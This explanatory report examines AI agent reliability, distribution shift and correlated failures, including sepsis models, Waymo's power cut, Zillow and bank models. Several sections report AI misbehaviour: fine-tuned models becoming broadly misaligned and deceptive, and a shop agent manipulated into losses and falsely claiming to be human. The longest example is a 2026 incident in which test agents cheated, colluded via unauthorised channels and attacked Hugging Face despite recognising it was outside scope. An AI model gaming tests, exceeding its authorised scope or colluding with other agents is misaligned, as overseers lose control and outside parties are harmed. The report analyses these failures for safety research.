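A harness is the software that links a model to its task. It passes observations to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and determines what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The foundation's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between steps, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

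ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, where low effort did worse than no reasoning at all, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It adds that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compressed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

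*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the interface as part of the task. A tester who changes the description, leaves out the images or adds a new kind of action creates a different environment, so comparisons between agents need to hold the interface fixed.

People can reasonably disagree about which score to believe. The 99.9% score is arguably the fairer measure of the model, because the Standard harness makes it forget things it had already worked out. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should cope with the minimal interface, and it now reports both scores. For a firm that depends on an agent, the gap between the scores matters more than either score, because an update to the harness can change the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Memory probably matters most when an agent has to learn something new, so an update that weakened it might do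 no visible harm until something unusual happened, such as the wholesaler's drought.

### Consistency and knowing when to stop

An agent that solves a problem once may fail when it tries the same problem again. Rabanser and colleagues applied their consistency score and eleven other measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

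Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as the format of dates. Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of models. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

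The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well but had more trouble with rewording, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little damage in a customer-service task, which allows only a few valid sequences of actions, but on an open-ended question it can start the agent on a different search, and the error then grows. The purchasing agent's routine orders resemble the airline customer-service tasks, while its search for cooking oil during a shortage is closer to GAIA's open-ended questions.

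To know when to call the manager, an agent must have lower confidence on the tasks it is about to get wrong, an ability called discrimination. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches results, is not enough. An agent that succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80% confidence every time is well calibrated, but the manager can't use that figure to find the 20 failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, discarding the answers in which an agent had least confidence barely raised accuracy for most models, though it helped somewhat more for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

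An agent that always succeeds is by definition perfectly consistent, so a sceptic could say that inconsistency is just incomplete ability. But firms tend to give better agents harder work, which keeps success rates in the middle range where consistency is lowest. The study covers only two sets of tasks with one harness for each, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a harness can matter. The newest models it tested predate Astra. The disturbances were also mild. Rabanser and colleagues say that they left out changes such as a database migration or a new version of a supplier's software, and even these are far less drastic than the closure of three suppliers in one week.

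### The systematic and random parts of error

An agent can make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is of each kind.

Suppose the right order is 100 cases of oil. An agent that orders 120 cases every time is 20 too high on average, and its squared error is 20² = 400, all of it systematic. Now take an agent that orders 80 cases half the time and 120 the other half. Its average is exactly right, but each order is off by 20, so its squared error is also 400, all of it random. Most agents would fall somewhere in between. One that orders 100 cases half the time and 120 the other half averages 110. The average is 10 too high, which contributes 10² = 100, and each order lies 10 away from the average, which contributes another 100. In general,

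average squared error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how far individual results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the agent that always orders 120, 100% for the one that switches between 80 and 120, and 50% for the last. For multiple-choice questions they used a similar split based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

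The researchers had several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, attempt each question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, but difficulty did not fully explain this result. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the random share of errors was considerably larger in the longer attempts.

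Greater size did not reliably make errors less random. In larger Qwen3 models, a smaller share of the errors on easy questions was random, but on the hardest questions that share stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

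This measure can rise even when a model improves, because it tracks the random share of the error rather than the total. If bias² falls from 300 to 50 and variance from 100 to 50, the total error drops from 400 to 100, but the random share doubles from 25% to 50%. Larger models made fewer errors overall.

Agents' errors affect a market less when they are independent, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 wholesalers each need 100 cases. If all their agents order 120, suppliers get orders for 12,000 cases when only 10,000 are needed, and they see a false surge in demand. If each agent independently orders 80 or 120 at random, the total will usually be within about 4% of 10,000. Individual firms still end up short or overstocked, but the market as a whole is barely affected. If the errors of capable agents are mostly random, there is less reason to fear that many will fail in the same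 direction at once. Some risk remains, because one shock could make every agent erratic on the same day, and different models may also share systematic errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but their tasks could not test that very well. Every task they used to measure bias had a known right answer, and they believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing on any of them. They say that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Unlike moving the coin in CoinRun, the science and coding questions did not separate two goals that had always gone together in training, so there was little chance of detecting a model that had learned the wrong one.

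The simplest remedy is to average several attempts. With o4-mini, combining the answers from *n* attempts cut the variance to roughly 1/*n* and left the bias unchanged. The purchasing agent could draft an order eight times and compare the drafts before placing it, but further attempts can't undo an error once the supplier has accepted the order.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some surprising behaviour comes from what a model learned rather than from random variation. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of examples from one kind of work. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with medical,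 financial and extreme-sports data.

The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data, and the share of its answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%. If a developer fine-tuned the wholesaler's purchasing agent on records of underhanded dealings with suppliers, the agent might also mislead the bank.

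Later work suggests the effect is much less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it in only 6 of 23 tests after correcting for the number of tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of answers from open models were misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models did become misaligned, but this depended on apparently minor features of the training data. A difference in answer length explained much of why a handful of good examples seemed to cure an affected model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

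The studies also disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports more severe effects in larger models, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. It found that deception increased fairly consistently, and that two models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer who checked only the overall rate could miss a large change in one kind of behaviour. All the models also became less coherent, so some of what looks like bad intent may be damage from the fine-tuning.

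A model can pick up bad behaviour from its instructions without further training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model eight harmful answers about finance or sport and then asked it unrelated questions. About a third of the model's answers were misaligned when the harmful answers appeared as examples for it to continue, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents. The researchers repeated this with ten sets of examples in each field and got 640 answers under each condition, so one unlucky set doesn't explain the gap. An agent that keeps a record of its past decisions is continually reading examples of how it behaves. The experiment suggests that a bad decision in that record could influence the agent more than the same decision in a report about another firm, though nobody tested this with a working agent.

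Ordinary distribution shift is a poor explanation for these results, because the models could give acceptable answers to the same questions before the fine-tuning or with the other framing. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar patterns of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models and could suppress the misbehaviour by acting on those patterns. This points to a shared disposition to give harmful answers, but calling it a learned goal may claim too much, because a model can have such a disposition without planning towards a goal.

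### An agent that ran a shop

The nearest real counterpart to the purchasing agent is Claudius, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that Anthropic and Andon Labs put in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. As Willison describes the set-up in *Project Vend*, the agent was told to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Anthropic's chat system.

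Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop run by its AI agent, Claudius, lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It did some tasks well, such as quickly finding suppliers for unusual requests. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better instructions and models could fix most of the failures.

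Much of that prediction came true within months. In the project's second phase, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and new tools made the business profitable, and it expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Without strict guidelines, the agent was too friendly to run a shop well.

A learned goal seems to explain the tungsten cube episode best. Claude's training rewards it for being helpful to the person it is talking to. In most conversations it also works for that person, but a shopkeeper has to refuse some customers for the owner's sake. General incompetence is a less likely explanation, because the agent understood the trade well enough to find suppliers. Distribution shift probably contributed too, since few customers try to trick a shopkeeper for fun. In the blazer episode, the agent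 had a wrong belief about its setting. These are only plausible readings of one small business. Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations together, so we can't tell which changes led to the improvement.

### The test incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents in several safety tests did things that nobody had authorised. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in August, spread across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The best evidence of why agents act this way comes from a much larger incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

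*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

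The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. The test required each agent to exploit one specified weakness, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the correct answers. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

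If the agents had known this, the attack would probably not have happened. They would still have cheated, only more quietly. The false belief explains where they directed their effort, but neither it nor confusion about the rules explains why they were willing to break them. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. But agents very rarely considered telling a human.

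Distribution shift may also partly explain this behaviour. The agents faced an impossible task alongside many other agents, both unusual conditions, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew soon joined it. However, the investigators note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the situation was less new to the models than to the people who ran the test.

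The best remaining explanation for the agents' willingness to cheat is a learned goal, something like getting a passing score by whatever means work. Their cooperation may have a different source. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed an interest in helping other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn from the result. A researcher told the investigators that training had rewarded collaboration between agents in certain cases. If so, the agents may have carried that habit into a setting where it did harm, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour.

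They also warn that there was so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to do much of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they did not check the figures on motives in detail. METR had earlier proposed a broader kind of inquiry into such incidents. The Decoder reports that this inquiry would also cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. This investigation did not address either question. OpenAI describes Astra, which it released after the incident, as its most aligned model and better at understanding what users intend, but that is the company's own assessment.

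The right fix depends on the explanation. A developer can correct a false belief by telling agents plainly how it will judge them, and can reduce the shift by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding agents that report them. Neither step is certain to change a goal the agent learned in earlier training. A purchasing agent told to find oil at last month's price during a drought also has an impossible task. The wholesaler needs to know whether the agent will tell the manager so or try to make the figures look right.

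## Distribution shift in systems already in use

Laboratory tests can show that a model behaves differently in a new setting, but showing that such changes have already harmed hospitals, lenders or passengers requires records from real use. A convincing case needs a record of how well the system worked before its surroundings changed, a clear account of what changed and when, and a measurement of how much worse the results became. Without the earlier record, it is hard to tell whether the change made the system worse or the system had always performed poorly.

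Under distribution shift, software keeps doing what it did before, in conditions where that no longer works. This excludes ordinary software faults, such as a trading program that runs obsolete code or a bad update that crashes computers around the world, because they would do the same damage even if conditions had not changed.

Four well-known cases meet this standard to different degrees, and none meets it fully. The best documented comes first.

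| Case | Record from before | What changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in US hospitals, 2020 | Alerts per day in 24 hospitals | COVID-19 arrived and hospitals cancelled operations | 43% more alerts; accuracy unknown |
| Waymo cars in San Francisco, 2025 | Only the company's statement that its approach worked in smaller power cuts | Traffic signals failed across a large part of the city | 1,593 long stops, some of them routine |
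| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Profit per home in the previous quarter | The housing market cooled and, allegedly, Zillow raised its offers | $304 million written down in one quarter, from several causes |
| UK banks' models, 2020 | None in the survey | The pandemic | About 35% of banks reported harm, of unknown size |

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to detect sepsis early. The model gives each patient a risk score, updates it regularly and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

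Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four hospital groups. In the two months before the first case, a steady 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 21% did. The hospitals then had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before the first case, but the model produced 43% more alerts, 1,363 a day instead of 953. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

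Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many of their healthier patients away. Even if none of these missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence could have raised the rate only from 9% to 14% (the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, presumably because the patients who did come were sicker or had a disease that was not in the model's training data.

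Those additional alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues documented a sudden jump in workload but did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the predictions got worse. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But many hospitals have built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even a correct warning about a COVID patient could start the wrong routine.

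The model also had weaknesses unrelated to the pandemic. Researchers usually judge such a model by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in tests by outside researchers. One of these tests was a 2021 study by Wong, Otles and colleagues. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and three others as finding that the model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, and that it misjudged their risk.

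Distribution shift was probably not the only cause of the gap between the developer's results and everyone else's. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Its developers had also checked its predictions against a non-clinical definition of sepsis. Both flaws would have made the model less useful even in a hospital exactly like those that supplied its training data.

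Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital group can tune on its own past patients. The 2026 study followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running silently. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four health systems, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within twelve hours.

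The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases, perhaps many more. Local tuning and local thresholds help with differences between hospitals, but they help much less with a new disease, because a hospital's past records don't contain it. The study's data, from 2023 to 2025, include no shock like the one in 2020.

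Monitoring still depends heavily on the individual hospital. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. Checking a model also becomes harder once it is in use, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and researchers later use those orders to decide who had sepsis. This can make the model look more accurate than it is. In this study, the recorded rate of sepsis stayed steady after the switch to the new version, which suggests the problem was small.

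### What banks reported in 2020

In spring 2020, the restaurants the food wholesaler supplied would have been closed and the shops selling out. A model trained on earlier years would have been of little use in predicting either. Lenders faced the same kind of problem, because a borrower's past income was suddenly a weaker guide to next month's.

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked 26 banks, which together held some 88% of UK bank assets, how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. The Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that around 35% of the banks, or about nine, saw a negative effect on performance. The Bank thought the likely reason was a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data alone.

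This is weak evidence about the size of the problem. The banks were judging their own models, and their answers show only whether an effect was small or large. The figure covers machine-learning models in general, including those used to detect money laundering, so it does not measure credit scoring alone. August 2020 was also early to judge lending decisions, because a lender learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying.

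*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) found that banks' use of the models stayed broadly stable and that the number of applications held steady or grew. Perhaps most models still worked well enough, or employees quietly overruled the ones that didn't. The Bank of England advised checking models continuously, because a single validation before use would not reveal a change of this kind.

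### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from their owners to repair and resell. It announced in November 2021 that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of that year it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

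Zillow blamed forecasting for the failure of its home-buying business, with chief executive Rich Barton saying home prices were far less predictable than the company had anticipated. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices about six months ahead and thought the business would need too much capital.

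The market had changed. Fortune (2021), using figures from Bank of America, reports that sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year before, and that this growth then fell to about 3%. These figures count homes sold and don't directly measure prices, but homes tend to take longer to sell in a slower market, so each price forecast has to look further ahead.

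*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), an order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out a different account from investors who sued the company. They allege that early in 2021 Zillow's forecasts were too low, so owners turned down its offers and it missed its buying targets. They say it then added a markup, which averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August, to the prices its algorithm and analysts had proposed. By their account, Zillow also cut its spending on repairs to save money, contractors refused the work, and unfinished homes piled up. Meanwhile, in some markets, it had begun making first offers without a human pricing expert.

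The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and at that stage a judge must treat factual allegations as true. Hagens Berman, the plaintiffs' law firm, lists the case as stayed in November 2024. Zillow itself supported one part of the story when it said that limits on its capacity to renovate and resell homes had held down its revenue.

If the markup was real, a rough calculation suggests that it could account for anything from about half of the write-down to nearly all of it. Zillow took in $1.173 billion from 3,032 homes, or about $387,000 each, so a markup of 4% to 8% would be roughly $15,500 to $31,000 per home. The $304 million write-down, divided by the 9,680 homes bought, is about $31,400 per home.

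This is an upper estimate of the damage from the markup. Zillow may not have applied the markup to every home, and some of it may have corrected forecasts that were too low. The homes Zillow bought may also have differed in price from those it sold.

A company can also overpay when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose ten homes are each worth $300,000, and the company offers what its model predicts, which is $290,000 for five of them and $310,000 for the other five. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers. The model's average error is zero, but the company loses $10,000 on every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, gives it as one possible reason for the failure. Adverse selection would have caused losses in calm years too,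 but larger forecasting errors increase them. The wholesaler's purchasing agent has the same problem if the suppliers quickest to accept its terms are the ones it has misjudged.

Zillow's loss was large and is well documented, but nobody can say exactly how much of it was due to distribution shift, because the company allegedly changed how it used the model while the market was also changing. This combination is probably common, since a firm that sees its forecasts are wrong is likely to intervene. Losses in an unusual period therefore often reflect both the model's failure and its owner's response.

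### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that was unsure could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gives a timeline of the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

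Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the power cut and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, but some reports have since wrongly described the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The total also includes stops in heavy traffic or behind other vehicles, and the filing has no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so the number of stops caused by the power cut is unknown.

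SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff had trouble reaching the company to get cars moved. The city's dispatch centre called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

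The driving software seems to have done fairly well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" by the company rather than a fault in the cars' software. The arrangement for getting help from people failed when a familiar problem, a dark traffic signal, occurred in thousands of places at once.

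### Why help runs out when everyone asks at once

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote operators, and each request takes one operator one minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the operators receive an average of 10 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3. More than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the operators soon catch up. On average, half the operators are idle, so the company appears to have more than enough of them.

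Then the power fails, and each moving car requests help once every 20 minutes. Requests arrive at 50 a minute, the operators can answer 20, and the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the growth slows. The queue settles when 400 cars are moving, because they make 400 ÷ 20 = 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. The other 600 cars are stopped, each for 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes. A fivefold increase in how often each moving car requests help has raised the wait from almost nothing to half an hour.

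A bigger fleet would have a worse shortage of operators in a power cut. Independent requests partly even out, so a company needs fewer spare operators per car as it grows. With 10,000 cars, the normal load would be 100 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and about 132 operators would give the same margin of safety as before. That is 13 operators per 1,000 cars instead of 20. But in a power cut the requests are not independent, and they would arrive at 500 a minute. That is nearly four times what the operators could handle, compared with two and a half times for the smaller fleet. A company that monitors only its normal waiting times would not notice this problem.

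Something similar probably happened at Waymo. The company introduced its confirmation requests early on as a precaution, says they worked in smaller power cuts, and is now adapting them to its current scale. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the company can add operators when demand rises. On the evening of the power cut, the operators still could not answer requests promptly.

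Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote help system treats every car as a separate problem. In the calculation above, some of the operators' answers would achieve nothing, because the car given permission to go would have another car in front of it.

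Waymo has since added an alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole district as without power, so that cars there treat the dark signals as part of an outage and send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake that left rubble on the streets, because the cars would have other reasons to send requests. At the hearing KQED covered, the company could not tell supervisors how many extra staff it had hired for such surges.

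An agent that stops and asks when it is unsure is usually safer than one that carries on. The wholesaler relies on this by having its agent ask a manager to approve unusually large orders. She might see three in a normal week, but in the week the sunflower harvest fails, nearly every order is unusual, and she must either leave suppliers waiting or approve orders without reading them.

### The bias toward reported failures

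All these cases became well known because something went wrong, so they can show that a kind of failure happens and how it works, but not how often it happens. Suppose 1,000 systems meet a sudden change and 50 of them fail. If people write about 40 of the failures and 10 of the 950 successes, 80% of the published cases are failures, although the true failure rate was 5%.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes failures look rarer than they are. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not give a number when regulators asked about the stalled cars in January 2026. Waymo published the count three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data in its regular reports confidential. The public learned the figure because hundreds of people had seen the cars and a regulator had the power to ask. A wholesaler whose agent overpays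 for oil all week has no reason to tell anyone, and its annual accounts may not show the loss separately.

Evidence that covers a whole group of systems is less affected by both problems, and it is more mixed than the evidence from incidents. About two thirds of the banks in the 2020 survey did not report harm to their models. Among the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger ones, but the changes varied a good deal at the smaller ones. Even the Waymo incident included thousands of successes. If the power had returned by 4 pm, the same cars, software and number of operators would have been an example of a system that coped with a large shift.

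### From narrow predictors to agents

Most of this evidence comes from systems much simpler than today's agents. The first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a risk. It could not detect that a pandemic had begun, and Waymo had to build a way to inform its cars that a district had lost power. A language-model agent can read the news, so the purchasing agent might find reports of a drought before the manager did. This advantage is a good reason not to apply the failure rates of old predictors to new agents.

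A nurse decided what to do about the number the sepsis model produced, but a purchasing agent places the order itself, without that check. An agent's performance is also harder to measure. A hospital can count alerts and later check who had sepsis, but a purchasing agent does many different jobs, and for some of them nobody can say afterwards what the right decision would have been. Even if the agent failed as often as the sepsis model, fewer of its failures would meet the standard of evidence.

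OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations in a simulation and also counted misbehaviour after release. Similar work could provide better evidence about language models, but OpenAI compared the simulation with ordinary use, rather than an ordinary week with an unusual one. Anthropic's shop and the attack on Hugging Face reveal more about agents at work, but neither case includes a failure rate measured before and after a known change.

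The lessons about staff workload in these cases are probably the most applicable to AI agents. The nurses' workload and the queue of waiting cars depended on how many messages arrived and how many people were there to answer them. A more capable model would change that only if it sent fewer requests for help in a crisis. Stopping the system may be harder with agents. When the University of Michigan paused its alerts, its doctors and nurses were still there and knew how to look for sepsis. A wholesaler that switches off its purchasing agent during a shortage has to find someone to take over buying the oil.

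## Why many agents could fail at the same time

If one wholesaler's purchasing agent fails during a shortage, its customers can buy oil from a competitor, unless the competitors' agents fail in the same week. The third premise of the argument is that many agents will fail together, because agents at different firms have much in common.

### What agents share

The most obvious shared cause is the model the agents run on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which major cloud providers offer general-purpose models and other companies adapt them for particular uses. Ten wholesalers could buy agents from ten software companies and still depend on one model. They might also not know its weaknesses, because knowledge of risks often stays with one company in the chain, probably for commercial confidentiality.

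Rival developers may have trained their models on much of the same text, including text that other models generated. If that text nearly always attributes a supplier's very low quote to surplus stock, agents built on several of these models may overlook the possibility that the supplier is short of cash.

A provider can update a model that thousands of firms use, so that all their agents start behaving differently in the same week. Agents also depend on outside tools, such as price feeds and payment services. If a feed lists the price of a bottle as the price of a case, the agents that use it will all act on the same wrong number, even if they run on unrelated models.

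Finally, one outside event can affect all the agents. A drought puts every wholesaler's agent in an unfamiliar situation at once, whatever software it runs on. Such an event can also expose a weakness that the agents have shared for years without harm.

### Why adding agents does not remove the risk

Suppose there are *N* agents and each fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *X* be 1 if an agent fails that day and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of each *X* is *p*(1 − *p*). The pairwise correlation *r* measures how strongly two agents tend to fail on the same days. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The covariance of any two agents' *X* values is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

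The share of agents that fail is the sum of all the *X*s divided by *N*. The variance of the sum contains *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*²:

variance of the share = [*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) × *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*²

= *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*]

With 10,000 agents and *p* = 1%, the average is 100 failures a day, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and almost every day has between 70 and 130 failures. If *r* = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 445. Since the number of failures can't fall below zero, a spread that large around an average of 100 means that many days have few failures and a few days have far more than 100.

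Adding agents shrinks the term 1/*N* but does not change the correlation *r*. If the number of agents rises from 10,000 to a million, the standard deviation of the share that fails falls from 0.1% to 0.01% when failures are independent, but stays at about 4.4% when *r* = 0.2. By this measure, 10,000 agents with that correlation spread the risk no better than five independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, raises the standard deviation among 10,000 agents from 10 failures to 100.

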